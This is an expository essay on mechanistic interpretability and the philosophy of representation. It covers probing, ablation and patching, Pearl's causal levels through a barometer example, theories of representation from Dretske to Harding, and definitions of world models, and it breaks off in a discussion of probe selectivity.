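# Internal representations and transferable causal models in neural networks

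## What it means to represent, to use and to model

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as the next word or a label. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by making small, repeated corrections on many examples. Engineers choose the procedure and the examples but do not specify the computations the finished network performs between input and output, and for most networks nobody fully knows what those computations are.

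Between its input and output, a neural network computes many intermediate numbers, and researchers have found patterns among them that match things outside the network, such as the sentiment of a review's writer or the location of a city. A pattern that stands for something is an internal representation, though philosophers disagree about what "standing for" requires. A causal model gives the consequences of intervening to change part of the world, which a record of correlations does not. A network may hold a representation that does not affect its output, or use one for a single task and fail as soon as conditions change.

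*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) begins its history of research on networks' internals in 1986, when David Rumelhart and his co-authors published the backpropagation training algorithm and inspected every weight of a network to see what rule it had learned. Networks soon became too large to inspect by hand. In the late 2010s, researchers mostly used statistical methods to read information from the numbers a network computes between its input and output. In 2017 and 2018, a few groups began altering those numbers and observing the effect on the output, and that approach spread after 2020. Both approaches are now part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

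### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers, called activations. The activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Each position in a layer's list of activations is called a unit, or neuron.

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a list of numbers for each token through all the layers. Each layer adds its output to these numbers instead of replacing them. The running sum, called the residual stream, equals the token's first encoding plus everything the layers so far have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers can therefore split the computation into separate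 contributions, one for each component that has added to the stream.

Two kinds of component write to it: attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head calculates a weight for every token it can draw on, then adds the weighted mixture of their information. In "Anna dropped the glass and it broke", a head might carry information about the glass to the position of "it". An MLP works on each position separately and transforms the information already there.

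A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers tend to look instead for directions, which are weighted combinations of many units. They say a network represents a property "linearly" when one such combination tracks it.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small model, usually just a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. They run the network on inputs for which they know the property, record the activations at one layer, fit the probe on part of the records and test it on the rest. If it predicts well, the property is decodable at that layer. They keep the probe simple because a powerful one could compute the property from more basic information in the activations. But even when the probe is simple, the network's later layers may not compute anything like what the probe computes. *Probing Classifiers*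 (Belinkov, 2021) counts this disconnect between the probe and the original network as a main limitation of the method.

Researchers intervene on activations to find out what those layers do. In ablation, they remove part of the activations, by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, and let the rest of the network run. In activation patching, they run the network on two different inputs, copy chosen activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output follows the copied part. In steering, they add a fixed pattern to the activations to push the output one way. Barez and colleagues give the example of a single direction in the residual stream that moves a language model towards or away from refusing a request.

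Mueller and colleagues express the result of such an experiment as an indirect effect. This is the difference between a measure of the output in an ordinary run and the same measure in a run where the activation has a different value. An indirect effect of zero means that this change to the activation did not affect the measure on this input.

### A toy network with an idle unit

Take a network small enough to check by hand. It receives the temperature in a cold store and the state of the door, and it should sound an alarm when the door is open. Between input and output it has two hidden units. The first, h₁, holds the temperature in degrees. The second, h₂, holds 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is shut. The output is

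alarm = 0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂.

A probe that puts weight 1 on h₁ and weight 0 on h₂ returns the exact temperature on every input. Yet ablating h₁ by setting it to zero doesn't change the alarm's behavior on any input. Patching leads to the same conclusion. In the first run, the temperature is 4 degrees and the door is shut; in the second, it is 15 degrees and the door is open. Copying h₁ from the second run into the first leaves the alarm silent, but copying h₂ makes it sound, even though the door in the first run is shut. Temperature and the state of the door are both decodable here, but only the state of the door is used.

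A unit is inert only relative to a task. If the network had a second output that used h₁ to switch on a cooling fan, h₁ would be in use, with its content unchanged.

The toy network also shows how two correct results can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose the staff prop the door open mostly when the store is warm. A probe given only h₂ will then predict the temperature better than chance, and ablating h₂ will silence the alarm. From these two findings, someone might wrongly infer that the alarm depends on temperature. A change in the output is therefore not enough to pass the test of use. The output has to change in the way the content predicts, and here changing the temperature while leaving the door as it is never affects the alarm.

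*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a less obvious example of an idle unit. The network adds three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds k and a third holds the whole sum, but the output depends only on the third unit. The network therefore does not add i and j first and then k, even though a probe finds i + j perfectly, as a person would expect if it did.

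Trained networks show the same split between what a probe can read and what the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, on an object-counting task. At the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens that covered the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. A poor probe score therefore does not show that part of a network is unused. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents activations using only a few active components at a time. Removing the features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output substantially more than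 removing equally large sets of features that only the probe relied on.

Interventions can also mislead. In the toy network, no other unit can replace a missing one, so a null result from ablation is conclusive. In a large network, other components can respond to an ablation, so its measured effect includes their response as well as the loss of the ablated part. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes transformers in which later components partly compensate for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies from input to input. It compares this with work on zebra finches, where briefly silencing one brain region disrupts song at once, while permanent damage to it causes a deficit from which the bird recovers.

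Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Patching can show that a component affects an answer without showing what it contributes. The middle-layer tokens in the counting experiment might carry the count in a form that the probes missed, or they might pass on an intermediate signal that later layers use to compute the count. To tell such accounts apart, researchers have to state what operation they think the component performs and use that to predict which downstream quantities should change and which should not.

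### The barometer

Even a complete answer to the question of use leaves another question open. A barometer is the standard example. In this example, air pressure is low on half of all days, and the barometer's needle matches the pressure 90% of the time. Rain falls with probability 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.2 otherwise. The needle is correlated with the rain because pressure affects both, but the needle has no effect on the rain.

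Someone who sees the needle read low should assign probability 0.9 to low pressure. The probability of rain is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For a high reading, the probability of rain is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.

Now someone opens the case and pushes the needle to low. The reading no longer carries information about the pressure, which is low with its usual probability of 0.5, so the probability of rain is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The needle points to low in both situations, but the correct forecast differs by 24 percentage points.

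In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), each variable has an equation written in terms of its direct causes. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves all the other equations unchanged. Pushing the needle therefore deletes the link from pressure to needle but keeps the link from pressure to rain. The encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability* adds that whatever sets the needle must not depend on the pressure. If a meteorologist forces the needle low only on days when she knows the pressure is low, rain will follow 80% of the time, even though the needle does not cause it. Setting the needle by a coin toss avoids this problem.

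Consider next a network trained on years of photographs of the needle together with records of whether it rained. It has a hidden unit n that equals 1 for a low reading and 0 for a high one, and its output is

chance of rain = 0.26 + 0.48 × n.

For the training data, this is the best forecast that can be made from the needle. The network's representation of the needle can be decoded, and the network uses it, since changing n from 0 to 1 raises the forecast from 0.26 to 0.74, as the representation's content predicts. If the needle is taped to low, the network will forecast a 0.74 chance of rain every day, though it will rain on half of the days.

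The comparison may seem unfair, because a photograph of a taped needle can look like any other photograph. The network could also be given a second input, m, which is 1 when someone has moved the needle and 0 otherwise. Nobody moved the needle in the training records, so any term multiplied by m is zero on every training example, and the data do not constrain its coefficient. The correct rule, which forecasts 0.5 whenever m is 1, fits the records perfectly, but so do the rule that ignores m and countless others. Which rule the network learns depends on its inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to learn when several fit the data.

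A learner's own actions can make a measurement uninformative about what it is meant to measure. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a hypothetical dog that can't observe the pressure but can raise a barometer's reading by touching it. Once the dog has touched the barometer, the reading no longer gives any information about the pressure.

### Pearl's three levels

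The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels, each needing more information than the one below. In his notation, P(rain | needle low) is the probability of rain given that one sees a low reading, and P(rain | do(needle low)) is the probability of rain given that one makes the reading low. The table applies the levels to the barometer.

| Level | Question about the barometer | Answer |
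|---|---|---|
| Association, or seeing | The needle reads low. How likely is rain? | 0.74 |
| Intervention, or doing | Someone pushes the needle to low. How likely is rain? | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual, or imagining | The needle read low and it rained. Would it have rained had someone held the needle at high? | Yes, with certainty |

The third answer comes from the three-step procedure described in the entry on causal models. We use what happened to update our beliefs about the conditions on that day, then override the equation for the needle, and then recalculate. That day's rain stays the same because the needle does not appear in the equation for rain. An ordinary intervention that sets the needle to the same position on a day we know nothing about gives 0.5.

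Other counterfactuals have no exact answer, even if we know every probability in the example. On a day with low pressure and rain, would it have rained had the pressure been high? A day could be wet at either pressure, dry at either, wet only at low pressure or wet only at high pressure. The known probabilities imply that days wet at either pressure and days wet only at low pressure together make up 0.8 of all days, while days wet at either pressure and days wet only at high pressure together make up 0.2. The share of days wet at either pressure can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, so the probability that it would still have rained can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Neither more data of the same kind nor experiments that set the pressure at random would narrow this range.

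Pearl (2018) argues in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that no amount of passive observation can settle a question about interventions. Suppose the barometer records contain only needle readings and rain. They fit the true account, in which air pressure causes both. They fit equally well a false account in which the needle causes the rain, with probability 0.74 when it is low and 0.26 when it is high. But if someone forces the needle low, the probability of rain is 0.5 under the true account and 0.74 under the false one. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that observational data leave interventions and counterfactuals undetermined for almost all causal models, a result that *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) takes as background.

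The word "alone" matters in Pearl's claim, because passive data can suffice when combined with causal assumptions. Suppose the records include the pressure, and we assume that pressure is the common cause of the needle's position and the rain and that nothing else links them. We can then take the frequency of rain at each pressure, weight it by how common that pressure is, and get 0.5 without touching a needle. The assumptions about what causes what have to come from outside the statistics.

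Pearl concluded in 2018 that deep learning remained at the level of association, and that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions that were new to it. His mathematics still holds, but his judgment of machines covered only the systems of that time, and how the mathematics applies to a given network depends on the data it was trained on. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places ordinary supervised learning at the first level, association, and multi-armed bandits, which repeatedly pick an action and observe the result, at the second, intervention. Language models are harder to place. A model trained on text does not intervene on anything during that training, but the text includes reports by people who have, as well as direct causal statements, such as that barometers do not make rain.

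### Two senses of "causal"

The word "causal" has had two meanings so far. A representation has a causal role in the network if changing the representation changes the output. A network has causal knowledge if it carries information about what causes what in the world, and so about what would happen under interventions. The notation makes the two easy to confuse, because Mueller and colleagues write an intervention on an activation with the same "do" that Pearl uses for an intervention on the world.

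In the barometer network, patching the activation for a low needle into a run on a photograph of a high one raises the rain forecast from 0.26 to 0.74. This is strong evidence that the activation has a causal role inside the network, but it does not show whether the network has any information about the effect of moving a real needle. A language model might have that causal knowledge without using it in a forecast. For example, it might answer correctly that pushing a needle does not bring rain, but still forecast rain from a photograph that plainly shows tape on the needle.

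Hu and colleagues warn of a related mistake, which is to assume that the mechanism inside a network is also the mechanism in nature. A network trained on weather data may predict well using computations quite unlike the processes that produce weather. Anything researchers find inside the network is only a hypothesis about the atmosphere until they test it separately on the atmosphere.

### Four questions

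For any network and any property of its domain, one can ask:

1. Decodable: can a probe recover the property from the activations?
2. Used: does changing the representation change the output in the way its content predicts?
3. Coherent: do the represented states, and the rules that connect them, fit together into one model of the domain?
4. Transferable: does that model still give correct outputs in a new task, or under changed conditions, that depend on the same structure?

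*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines "world model" in a way that makes the first two questions precise. In its example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a living room, the input is a camera image, and the model is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains this model if a simple function of its activations always gives the same floor-plan position as a simple description of the real room would. It uses the model if that position is enough to determine the motor commands. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could extract it from the raw input. The cold-store network fails this last condition because its hidden units merely copy the temperature and door values from its input.

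Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network can meet their definition by representing the current state without representing how it changes. They also refuse to infer from good behaviour that a system has a model. A program could correctly predict every next board of tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but they see little point in saying that it has a model of the game.

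A network can use many representations without having a model, because those representations may not agree with one another. For example, a weather network might have one output for umbrella advice, which relies on the needle, and another for picnic advice, which relies on the colour of the sky. On some mornings it would recommend both an umbrella and a picnic. Interventions would confirm that the network uses both representations, but the two pieces of advice would not come from a single estimate of the chance of rain. The network would have only a bag of heuristics, a collection of local rules that mostly work.

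A network's representations can be coherent without transferring to new conditions. The barometer network has one estimate of rain, and everything it derives from that estimate could be consistent, but it still fails when the needle is taped because it has learned only an association between the needle and rain. A causal model does better because its parts are separable. Taping the needle breaks the link from pressure to needle but not the link from pressure to rain, so a forecaster who knows both links can discard the first and keep the second. Pearl argues for this reason that robustness to changed conditions requires a causal model of the environment, and a more recent theorem connects an agent's ability to adapt to having learned such a model. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret than a success, because the network may lack the model or may have one that doesn't affect its output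 on the new task, just as the temperature in the cold store had no effect until someone connected the fan.

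## What philosophers and theorists require of a representation

If a probe can recover a property from a network's activations, the activations are correlated with that property. Most philosophers of mind think representation requires more than correlation, but they disagree about what else it requires.

### Why correlation is too cheap

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition of explaining representation in terms of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer carries information about temperature. It points out that if carrying information were enough, nothing in particular would stop language models from representing the world, since probes find information about the world inside them.

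The philosopher Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H(X), the entropy of X, is the average surprise in learning the value of X, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. In the barometer example, high and low pressure are equally likely, so the entropy of the pressure is 1 bit. The needle matches the pressure 90% of the time, so reading it leaves 0.47 bits of surprise. The needle therefore carries the difference, 0.53 bits, about the pressure. By the same calculation, it carries 0.17 bits about the rain.

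The measure is symmetric, so the rain also carries 0.17 bits about the needle, but nobody would say that rain represents a barometer. Almost everything correlates with many other things. Yetman's map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. And a clever enough decoder can find information almost anywhere. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, imagine throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. This might work with the right apparatus, but the pond does not represent the word. Neuroscientists have the same problem. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity in broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised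 the object.

### A frog, a fly and a pellet

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves past. Philosophers often use this example because it involves only an eye, an internal signal and the muscles that respond to it. If someone flicks a dark pellet past the frog, the signal fires and the frog snaps at the pellet. It seems natural to say the frog made a mistake, and a theory of representation should explain what the mistake was.

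The simplest causal theory, which holds that a signal represents whatever causes it, can't account for error. If both flies and pellets cause a signal, its content would be "fly or pellet", which is true when a pellet goes by. Any other cause would widen the content in the same way, so the signal could never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls this "the disjunction problem". It also notes that many philosophers consider the capacity for misrepresentation essential to representation. For example, a belief that today is sunny has that content only if it would be false were today not sunny.

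Fred Dretske began with a strict notion of information, which he called indication. A signal in a frog indicates a fly only if a fly is there and, given normal background conditions, the signal makes this certain. Indication therefore cannot be false. Dretske then proposed that a signal represents what it has the function of indicating. A representation can be false because a signal can fail to perform its function. The frog's signal has the function of indicating flies because of what such signals did for earlier frogs, and it fails to perform that function when a pellet sets it off.

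Dretske himself pointed out that it can be unclear which function a state has. His example was ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that guide them down into oxygen-free sediment, and a person holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their death. In that case the magnets misrepresent if their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Natural selection favoured indicating both, because the bacteria detect oxygen-free conditions by detecting magnetic north. Likewise, the frog's signal might have the function of indicating flies or of indicating small, dark, moving things, and on the second reading the pellet causes no mistake. In 1986 Dretske proposed that only creatures able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing have representations with determinate content, but he later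 seems to have dropped this as a general requirement.

Ruth Millikan's theory gives more weight to whatever responds to the signal. She treats a representation as a message from a producer, here the frog's visual system, to a consumer, here the mechanism that works the tongue. Its content is whatever had to be true for the response to do its job on the past occasions that explain why frogs still have this mechanism. Snapping at small, dark things helped frogs only when those things were food, so the content is "frog food here now", which is false of the pellet. *Teleosemantics* applies the same reasoning to monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call and look up at another. The first call means "leopard" and the second "eagle", because each response helps the monkeys survive when that predator is near.

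Millikan's theory sometimes gives surprising answers about what a state represents. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures, the kimu, who gain through a mutation a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, which happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Pietroski thinks the state represents red. On Millikan's theory it represents the absence of predators, since that is what made the response useful.

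For neural networks, training may take the place of natural selection. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that training selects internal states for their effects, which gives them functions. If so, the barometer network has the same ambiguity as the frog. Training kept the unit n because n improved the rain forecasts, which it did because the needle tracked the pressure. When someone tapes the needle to low, n is still correct if it represents the needle's position, and the fault lies in the rule that turns n into a forecast. If n represents low pressure, n itself is wrong on half of all days. Both interpretations fit every activation and every output, so no intervention on the network alone can decide between them.

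### What the word "representation" explains

William Ramsey questions whether such states should be called representations. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he sets out the "job description challenge", which is to explain what a state does, as a representation, that makes it useful to call it one. He argues that most of the states cognitive scientists call representations fail this challenge. According to Sprevak's review of the book, Ramsey thinks scientists could describe these states as causal relays instead and carry on much as before. He compares them to the solid spheres that astronomers once thought carried the stars around the Earth. Copernicus kept the spheres even though he had removed a main reason for believing in them by explaining the apparent motion of the stars by the Earth's rotation.

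According to Akagi's *Representation Re-construed*, Ramsey objects to the "receptor notion" of representation, under which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. That notion applies to the frog's fly-detecting cells, but also to the mechanism that detects prey in a Venus flytrap. If that mechanism is just a switch and represents nothing, it is hard to see why the frog's cells would represent anything.

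*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) summarises Nicholas Shea's theory, varitel semantics, which applies to robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. On this theory, a state represents a condition if it carries information about that condition and this information helps explain how the system manages the behaviour. The system can exploit a correlation, as between smoke and fire, or a correspondence in structure, as between a map and a city. In the frog, the correlation between signal and food explains why snapping usually feeds it, and the absence of food explains why snapping at the pellet doesn't. A chain of relays explains why the tongue moves, but not why some snaps feed the frog and others don't.

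This gain is modest for a frog with one signal and one response. It is greater in another of Shea's examples, a squirrel that reliably reaches a bird feeder under varied conditions. A purely physical explanation would differ each time, but the squirrel's representation of the feeder's location explains every success. Ward (2026) proposes a related test, under which a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can help bring about an outcome through different kinds of behaviour.

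Yetman thinks that Shea ties representation too closely to success. Someone who always lines up a map's compass rose the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they still have a map. Yetman therefore requires only that a state carry information that enables robust behaviour, successful or not, and that the state play a part in the mechanism that produces that behaviour.

### Small-scale models

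Unlike the frog's signal, which is either on or off, a model has parts, and the relations between those parts stand for relations in the world. In the 1940s, the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the human mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events.

Suppose a frog had a structural representation of a hidden fly's movement. A fly moving at 10 centimetres per second disappears behind a leaf 5 centimetres wide. A chain of ten cells in the frog stands for ten positions behind the leaf, half a centimetre apart. Activity passes along the chain at one cell every twentieth of a second, so it reaches the end after half a second, and the frog aims at the far edge of the leaf just as the fly comes out. Because the activity continues without any light from the fly to drive it, the chain is not well described as a relay. The chain can also misrepresent the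 fly's position, for instance if the fly has landed on the leaf. Ramsey accepts that structural representations of this kind do function as representations.

Li and colleagues give the example of place cells and grid cells in rat brains, which help the animals navigate. Millikan's theory also allows representations to have structure. The direction and length of a honeybee's waggle dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar, so a change in the dance matches a change in the place it represents.

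But correspondence is as easy to find as correlation if any pairing is allowed. We can pair the ten cells with the ten positions in a scrambled order, or with ten successive popes. Shea avoids this problem by requiring the system to exploit the correspondence. Another solution is to allow only simple pairings.

### Harding's three tests

Harding takes three conditions that philosophers widely accept and works out how to test each one in a language model, without choosing between these theories. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She regards these conditions as building blocks that different theories of representation can adapt.

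An ordinary probe tests whether the activations carry information about the property. If the probe's average error on new inputs is low enough, the activations must carry at least a certain amount of mutual information about the property.

To test whether a network uses an activation's information about a property, researchers ablate some of that information, which should make the output worse. They don't know how the later layers read the activation, so Harding proposes using many probes as stand-ins for those layers. The ablation must make every plausible, successful probe less certain about the property, while leaving probes for other properties roughly unchanged.

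She illustrates the need for the second requirement with BERT, an early transformer, and the sentence "The man with the children [blank] at us." BERT correctly assigns "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Suppose researchers remove the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT then assigns the two verbs equal probability. BERT may have been using grammatical number, but the change could also have produced this result by scrambling the information about which noun is the subject.

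To test for misrepresentation, researchers correct the activation and see whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers would change the activation until the probes classified the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then gave a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the activation had misrepresented the word. Activation patching doesn't quite test this, because it copies the activation from another sentence, which may differ from a corrected version of the original activation.

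Suppose h₁ holds a value of 4 degrees when the cold store is actually at 15. Correcting the value would not affect the alarm, so by Harding's test h₁ does not misrepresent the temperature. Millikan's theory implies the same, because no consumer relies on the value.

Yetman doesn't list misrepresentation as a separate condition, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for its purposes. That paper requires a representation to meet four conditions to count as a belief: accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. Accuracy and use roughly match Harding's first two conditions, while the other two have no counterpart in hers. Harding keeps misrepresentation because people often study a model to find out why it fails, and a misrepresentation can explain a failure.

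### A definition of "world model"

Harding's tests deal with single properties, while the definition of a world model by Li and colleagues, illustrated earlier by the robot vacuum cleaner, covers the state of a whole domain. In this definition, a world W produces the input X through an observation process α, and the network turns X into an output Y. Splitting the network at one layer gives a function f₁ that turns X into activations Z and a function f₂ that turns Z into Y. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same split to distinguish claims about how a representation forms (f₁) from claims about whether the network uses it (f₂).

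The model M is a simplified set of states. One function, φ₁, gives the simplified state for each state of the world, and another, g, reads a simplified state from the activations. The network contains the model if both give the same answer for every state w of the world:

φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

In practice, approximate agreement is enough, though a loose match may mean that the network combines a model with heuristics. Both φ₁ and g must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Otherwise we could pick any g, define φ₁ as whatever the right-hand side produced, and find a "model" in any network. Often g is a linear probe. When the world is too complicated to describe mathematically, it may be enough for φ₁ that people can make the judgement themselves.

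Their main example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to be a state-of-the-art predictor of whether a review was positive or negative.

| Symbol | Role in the definition | In the sentiment example |
|---|---|---|
| W | World | The reviewers and their emotions |
| α | Observation | Writing and collecting the reviews |
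| X | Input | The text of a review |
| Z | Internal state | The activations of the neurons |
| Y | Output | The next character |
| M | Model | The writer's sentiment |
| φ₁ | From world to model | A person's judgement of the sentiment |
| g | From internal state to model | Reading the value of one neuron |

The condition that a model must be **learned** is easy to overlook. It means that nothing as simple as g could read the model straight from the input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of many facts about the world, so Li and colleagues want more evidence before they call the linear maps of places and dates in language models learned. A theorem by Floris Takens also shows how much an input can already contain. If a system's state has n dimensions, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct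 the state. A pendulum's state consists of its position and velocity, so five readings of its position are enough. A network that receives these readings and represents the velocity may have added very little to them.

A model is **emergent** if no comparably simple function could extract it from the output. Finding sentiment inside a network trained to label sentiment would not be surprising, because the task requires it, but predicting the next character does not obviously require it. "Emergent" here does not mean appearing suddenly during training.

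A model is **causal** if it determines some aspect of the output that varies. Radford and colleagues tested this by fixing the sentiment neuron's value while the network generated text. The network produced negative reviews when the value was zero and positive reviews when it was one. A model is **causally complete** if it determines the entire output. The sentiment neuron does not, because we can rarely predict the next letter just from knowing that a review is positive. Li and colleagues mention a later paper that casts doubt on the neuron's role in prediction, but they consider the paper's results unclear.

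Finally, a model is **local** if these relations hold only for part of the world. An example is a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in a restricted setting. Researchers found that it represented the state of that setting, but they had no evidence that the representation explained any of its behaviour on other text. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

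The concept of a local model helps describe what goes wrong in the barometer network. If M is the position of the needle, the network still has the right model after someone tapes the needle, since the photograph shows where the needle points. If M is the air pressure, the network has an approximate model only on days when nobody has touched the barometer. In either case the model is causally complete, because n determines the whole forecast, but it is not emergent, because n can be calculated from the forecast.

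In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, a world model usually includes both the current state and how actions change it. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out actions, so a network could satisfy all of their conditions without containing any information about how an action would change the state.

### What understanding requires

People who debate whether language models understand anything also disagree about how much to demand of a system's internal structure. Beckmann and Queloz oppose the deflationary view that a language model matches statistical patterns in text and grasps nothing behind them. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and distinguish three levels. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing, such as "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and a photograph of the Golden Gate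 Bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracks how those facts change. Principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with a compact procedure that connects them.

Their evidence for the first level includes a feature that Anthropic researchers found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude said that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can control the output, but such an extreme setting is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use. Millière and Buckner caution that the effects of an intervention should not be explainable merely as a disturbance that takes the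 network away from its training data. Beckmann and Queloz also accept that models use crude heuristics alongside more sophisticated mechanisms, so they think researchers should ask which mechanism a model uses for a particular task.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives an account of understanding that applies to neural networks in general. A system understands a property of a target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, stable "bridge principles" link the model to the target, and the model supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts the data better than chance. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and a system that has only memorised its training data has none. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in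 Mechanistic Interpretability*, also connect understanding with compression, but point out that compressing data into a zip file doesn't generally help anyone understand it better.

Freeborn concludes that deep learning systems often understand, but in a "fractured" way. Their internal variables tend not to match the natural variables of the domain, and they rely on many fragments of competence that work locally, with few general principles connecting them. This would explain why the same system can seem very capable on some problems but fail badly on others. He sets language models aside for now because they raise two separate questions: whether they understand language, and whether that gives them an understanding of the world.

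Other researchers prefer to judge a system by its behaviour, especially under new conditions. Li and colleagues contrast their own definition with the behavioural approaches of Keyon Vafa and colleagues and of Yann LeCun. Behaviour matters because a diagram of the barometer network's internal features is of little use if the network fails whenever someone tapes the needle. But the conditions must be new to the network, since a model that has seen the test questions during training is, in Millière and Buckner's comparison, like a student who found the answer key online. Networks can memorise on that scale, and some have learned completely random labels for their training examples. Yet Freeborn notes that the same kinds of network generalise well when the labels follow a real pattern, so the capacity to memorise doesn't show that a particular network has done so.

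### Should a model have to transfer?

One could settle part of this dispute by definition, counting a network as having a model only if the model works under new conditions. There is a good case for doing so. Beckmann and Queloz themselves describe understanding as something that lets an agent handle new circumstances and make counterfactual predictions. Li and colleagues, who leave transfer out of their definition, say the crucial question is often whether good performance has any chance of generalising beyond the current tests. A definition without transfer might also count as models many internal patterns that are of little use.

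Yetman's robustness condition is a partial step in this direction. It requires behaviour to withstand minor changes in the surrounding conditions, including changes that never happen. The barometer network could meet this condition by handling smudged photographs and poor light, and still fail when the needle is taped.

The main argument against making transfer part of the definition is that transfer depends on more than the model. Someone who reads the compass rose the wrong way round gets lost even with an accurate map. Likewise, if a network's output layer doesn't use an accurate model for a new task, retraining that layer alone might fix the problem. If the definition required transfer, we would have to say that the network had no model until the retraining, even though the retraining didn't change the model.

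It is also unclear how far a model should have to transfer. A map of Toronto is no help in Montreal, but it is still a map. A definition that required transfer would have to specify the new conditions in which a model must work, and people who chose different conditions would disagree about which networks have models.

Researchers would like to know whether networks with coherent models cope better with change than networks with a bag of heuristics. Experiments cannot answer this question if coping with change is part of what "model" means, because the answer is then yes by definition.

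## Grammatical information that can be read but is not used

To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", a language model has to take the verb's number from "keys" and ignore "cabinet". Language models usually get this right, and probes find in their activations the grammatical facts that would help, such as a noun's number or each word's part of speech. In the late 2010s, many researchers treated the probe results as an explanation of the behaviour. From 2019 on, several groups tested whether that was justified, first by examining the probes and then by removing the information the probes had found.

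### What a probe's accuracy is worth

A probe that names the part of speech of 97% of words may have found parts of speech in the activations, or it may have only identified each word and memorised its usual tag during the probe's own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) separates these possibilities with a control task. It uses the same sentences and the same 45 tags, but each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, so "cabinet" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it occurs. A network cannot have learned these random tags from its training, so a probe can predict them only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

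They tried several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

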